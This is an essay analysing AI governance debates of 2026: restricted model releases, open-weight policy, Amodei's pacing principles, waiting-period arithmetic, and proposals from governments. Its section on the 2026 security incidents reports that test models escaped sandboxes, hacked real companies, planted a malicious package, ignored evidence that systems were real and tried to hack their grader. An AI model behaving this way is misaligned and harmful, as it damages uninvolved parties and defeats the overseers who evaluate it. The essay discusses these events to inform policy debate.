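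Some sellers of closed models signed the letter, which weakens the idea that they all want open models banned. But the letter opposes sweeping restrictions, so a signatory could still support a narrow one. Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all among the first 25 signatories, had also benefited from restricted access as launch partners for Mythos Preview.

People who wanted to restrict open models had a new example in the events of June. The government got Fable 5 withdrawn within hours because Anthropic controlled it, but could not do the same to Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it. If a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify a recall, an open model with the same hacking ability should be more worrying. Chinese developers also have little reason to seek the American government's approval, so a voluntary framework will not restrain them.

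This argument applies to any open model that is good enough at hacking, wherever its developer is based. A ban on Chinese models alone would suit a different aim, such as reducing American dependence on Chinese technology. It would stop law-abiding American businesses from using the models, while criminals and foreign governments could keep their copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at certain points in the supply chain. Wider rules would also face constitutional obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government limited room to regulate open-weight models.

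### How long a head start lasts

A restricted release helps defenders only until someone else offers a similar model. On 26 June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. This was only one test, and OpenAI ran it on its own model. OpenAI also found that Sol could identify flaws in two web browsers but could not build a complete working attack on either without help. Still, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival seems to have lasted for months at most.

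Open-weight models probably take longer to catch up. If the lag of seven to ten months that Amodei estimated for DeepSeek also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with similar abilities would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because Amodei was comparing general ability and the gap may have changed since. Running the same hacking tests on Mythos Preview and the best open models would give a better one.

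A delay of that length can help if defenders use it to fix what they find, but it is too short to support a lasting monopoly like the one the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed for nuclear materials. Anthropic has nevertheless kept renewing its restriction. When it released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September, it again limited the stronger Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

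Nobody can yet say whether these limits prevented an attack, because nobody knows what hackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April. The framework's effect is also hard to judge from outside. If a developer quietly agreed to postpone a model after GPT-5.6, its competitors and customers might never find out.

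## Calls to slow development after the security incidents of 2026

The American government's limits of June 2026 governed who could use a finished model. In July OpenAI disclosed that two models it was still testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Limits on the use of finished models could not have prevented this accident. About a week after the disclosure, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down. By the end of November the head of Anthropic wanted Congress to let the government stop a training run.

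### The break-ins and how people read them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the attackers as a swarm of agents that acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

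Other developers also disclosed accidents. Anthropic reported four between 30 July and 9 September, all of which happened during tests of its models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access, and they broke into real systems. One model put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

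Parts of this fit older arguments about AI. The agents broke into other computers, as Omohundro had expected of his chess-playing robot. The attack on the grader resembles Russell's problem of the incomplete objective, since a system trained to score well may do so more easily by changing the score than by doing the work. The agents' self-sacrifice is compatible with the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom described. They expected systems to protect themselves only as a means to their goals, and an agent loses little by stopping if others will carry on with the same goal.

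In November Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, described a similar problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. Forbes Australia reported that month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. The break-ins are evidence that training can go wrong in the way Christiano described, but they offer much less support for his three-year timeline.

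Someone who works in computer security might see the same events as ordinary failures. Companies had tested powerful hacking tools without properly sealing off the tests, and in Anthropic's cases the company had asked the models to hack. The remedies would be familiar, such as cutting network connections, limiting permissions and watching more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that people would control AI in this way. Ordinary failure explains Anthropic's accidents better than OpenAI's. A hole in the test environment accounts for how OpenAI's agents got out, but not for why they attacked systems unrelated to their task.

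Both readings support better containment, but they differ on whether it will keep working as models improve. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no calculation. That estimate is below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

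### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) listed signatories including OpenAI's chief scientist, one of OpenAI's co-founders, some of Anthropic's co-founders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. More than 1,300 people eventually signed.

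They warned that AI might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, theirs asked only for the option to buy time. This made it easier to sign, because people could support developing the tools without agreeing to use them that year.

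John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later helped start another AI company, wrote in a comment on his signature that such a letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has no reason to go first while it doubts they will follow, and a public list of signatures from senior people at those rivals gives it some reason to doubt them less. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for coordination themselves before the government became involved.

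OpenAI agreed that the industry might need to pace development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", and Meta declined to comment. In a podcast interview the same week, Sam Altman said society might need time "to harden around these new capability levels". Demis Hassabis had recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

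### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei published his own case for slowing down on 12 September. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10 per cent.

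Amodei still thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models about how systems go wrong.

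That is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker one about government. The 2023 letter also called for using the pause to set up rules, regulators and audits. Amodei now wants much the same things, and officials could have started on them in 2023 no matter how weak the models were.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that two months later METR found that AI's help had nearly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving.

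His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
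3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. Altman, Musk and Hassabis said within hours that they agreed.

### From a draft bill to five principles

In October it emerged that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Safety campaigners objected that this would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*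 (2026), Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

The word "imminent" was a serious weakness because a regulator would have had to wait until a particular disaster was close. Amodei had argued for pacing on the grounds that safety work needs time before then. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but it shows that a worrying failure can fall far below that threshold.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a stronger law:

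| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or testers they license look for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and other areas of national security |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check safety practices at every frontier company |
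| Speed limit | A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build later ones |
| Pacing | A qualified agency holds back models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards |

Under the second principle, the government could block internal training as well as a release. Amodei's condition is that officials follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic had reason to insist on this after losing two models to an export order in June.

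For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now preferred capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) calls the second and fifth principles together close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. If Parekh is right, Anthropic's public position had changed a lot in six weeks.

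Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and monitoring. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

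OpenAI replied the same day with an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman. As Parekh summarizes it, they wanted companies to share limits on how far AI's abilities could exceed people's, and to raise those limits only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. They proposed no waiting period or role for government, so a company that broke the limits would face no penalty.

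### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei suggested that the legally required wait initially last 60 to 90 days and that a regulator be able to extend it. Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company may still use the new model for safety research.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies should stop. He had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. A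 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

The real delay would be shorter, because the company could go on doing research with its previous model. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days costs *W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of progress. Over six generations, the totals are:

| Wait after each model | Each model doubles research speed | Each model makes research ten times as fast | All research stops during the wait |
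|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 76 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 324 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 486 days | 540 days |

The wait has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, which is a point in favour of the design. But Anthropic's own version would gain less than three months in any of these cases, and Amodei had hoped for a year or two. A 90-day wait might gain a year, but only if each new model sped up research enormously. The calculation leaves out the fifth principle, which would let an agency hold a model back until its safeguards were adequate.

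Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep its wait short. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and even the six-week training delay was significant compared with that gap. The Straits Times saw the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares since 19 November.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has a deeper objection to Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to lead the industry so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them does not justify hurrying everyone towards superintelligence. He does agree with Amodei about state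 laws and liability.

### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Many replies to Amodei were more about who would hold power than how fast AI should develop. Roland Lescure, a French minister, suspected that the leaders in AI wanted to protect their position, and Trent calls the word "frontier" a moat against competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia might be left with unsold chips after a slowdown, dismissed the call for one.

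A waiting period that applied only to the most advanced models would, by itself, have the opposite effect, because it would help the companies behind the leader. Suppose one company is two months ahead of the next and has to wait 60 days before using its best model for research. The second company would face no such delay until its own model was as good, and by then the leader may have lost much of its advantage.

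A developer that reaches a capability threshold has to satisfy an agency before going further. The evaluators, security staff and tests this requires cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand. A large company can spare 100 people for safety work, but a start-up may not employ that many. Companies that helped to write the standards will also have arranged their work to meet them. Thresholds could therefore keep the number of developers small even if no law limited it.

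If an agency required a company to protect a powerful model's parameters from theft, the company could not publish them. It could still publish models below the threshold. Amodei's principles do not explicitly ban open-weight models, but this requirement could exclude them from the frontier more completely than the cost of compliance would.

The answer also depends on which developers the law covers. David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier, an amount GPT-4 had already passed in 2023. In a post republished in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. But a framework Anthropic published in June covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more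 than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, as Radar Digital notes.

Under that second test, the law would apply to the richest companies and exempt most start-ups, so it would be hard to describe as a way for established companies to shut out new competitors. But a small developer with an efficient method could build a dangerous model without being subject to any of the five duties, and a start-up that grew past the limit would become subject to all of them at once.

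Agreements between companies could protect the leaders more directly. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products, because customers would wait longer for improvements while the companies spent less on competing. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also said that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. A speed limit set by a regulator would avoid the conflict with competition law, since the companies would not be agreeing with each other.

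Finally, Amodei would keep advanced chips, remote computing and trade secrets from China while American companies slowed down. Slowing the leaders would, by itself, tend to change the existing ranking. Combined with export controls on the rivals most likely to overtake them, it could preserve that ranking.

### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere, but he does not think these are reasons to let the industry design its own oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay the sale of the company's shares.

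Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that if the evaluators earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's own backers paid them properly, they would depend on the people they were checking. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

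Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public. He wanted the evaluators to be compulsory and the government to be able to block training. Requiring evaluators would not by itself settle who pays them or where they work afterwards. The rule would also be easier for Anthropic to comply with than for its rivals, because Anthropic had already let evaluators in. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that society needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Without it, a public agency would have to hire its inspectors from the firms it inspects.

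Scott (2026) makes a wider criticism in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, published by the activist website Truthout. The article compares the employees' letter with one that Nvidia and others had released four days earlier in favour of open-weight models. Although the letters seem to ask for opposite things, Scott argues that they concern different levels of one industry. Open models would spread AI through the economy and public life, while a small circle of companies would build the most advanced systems and help to define their dangers. Neither letter offered the public much say in whether this should happen.

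Scott's account of where the two letters lead is persuasive, and it holds even if the signatories did not plan that outcome. But a two-tier industry already exists, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Pacing development would add official rules to this division. Those rules could strengthen the upper tier's position or make it accountable, depending largely on whether the agency had its own staff and the power to refuse.

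Anyone suspicious of the companies' motives also has to consider what slowing down costs them. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that the cost may be lower than it looks, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay. Technology shares were recovering at the time and Anthropic was joining several stock indexes, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the news, though it does suggest that the news did not frighten them.

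### What governments proposed

On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it has the weakness he described two months later, when he wrote that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

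That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would apply to every developer, so it would not reserve superintelligence for a few. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill's list of traits would criminalize AI already in use. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is closer to Amodei's speed limit.

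Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised comprehensive legislation on AI. Cohen expects President Trump to veto any new regulation and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate on safety.

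On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay was published, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact would not limit who may build AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, an advantage over plans that begin with American allies, but most countries are not members. Burnham indicated that the international principles should come before a British law.

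China's government has also become more openly concerned. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

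Concern in both Washington and Beijing makes an agreement easier to imagine, and in September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A joint limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to negotiate on Amodei's terms. Like the Baruch Plan, those terms would preserve the leading country's advantage while the two sides built trust. China would have to slow down while it was behind and still under American chip controls.
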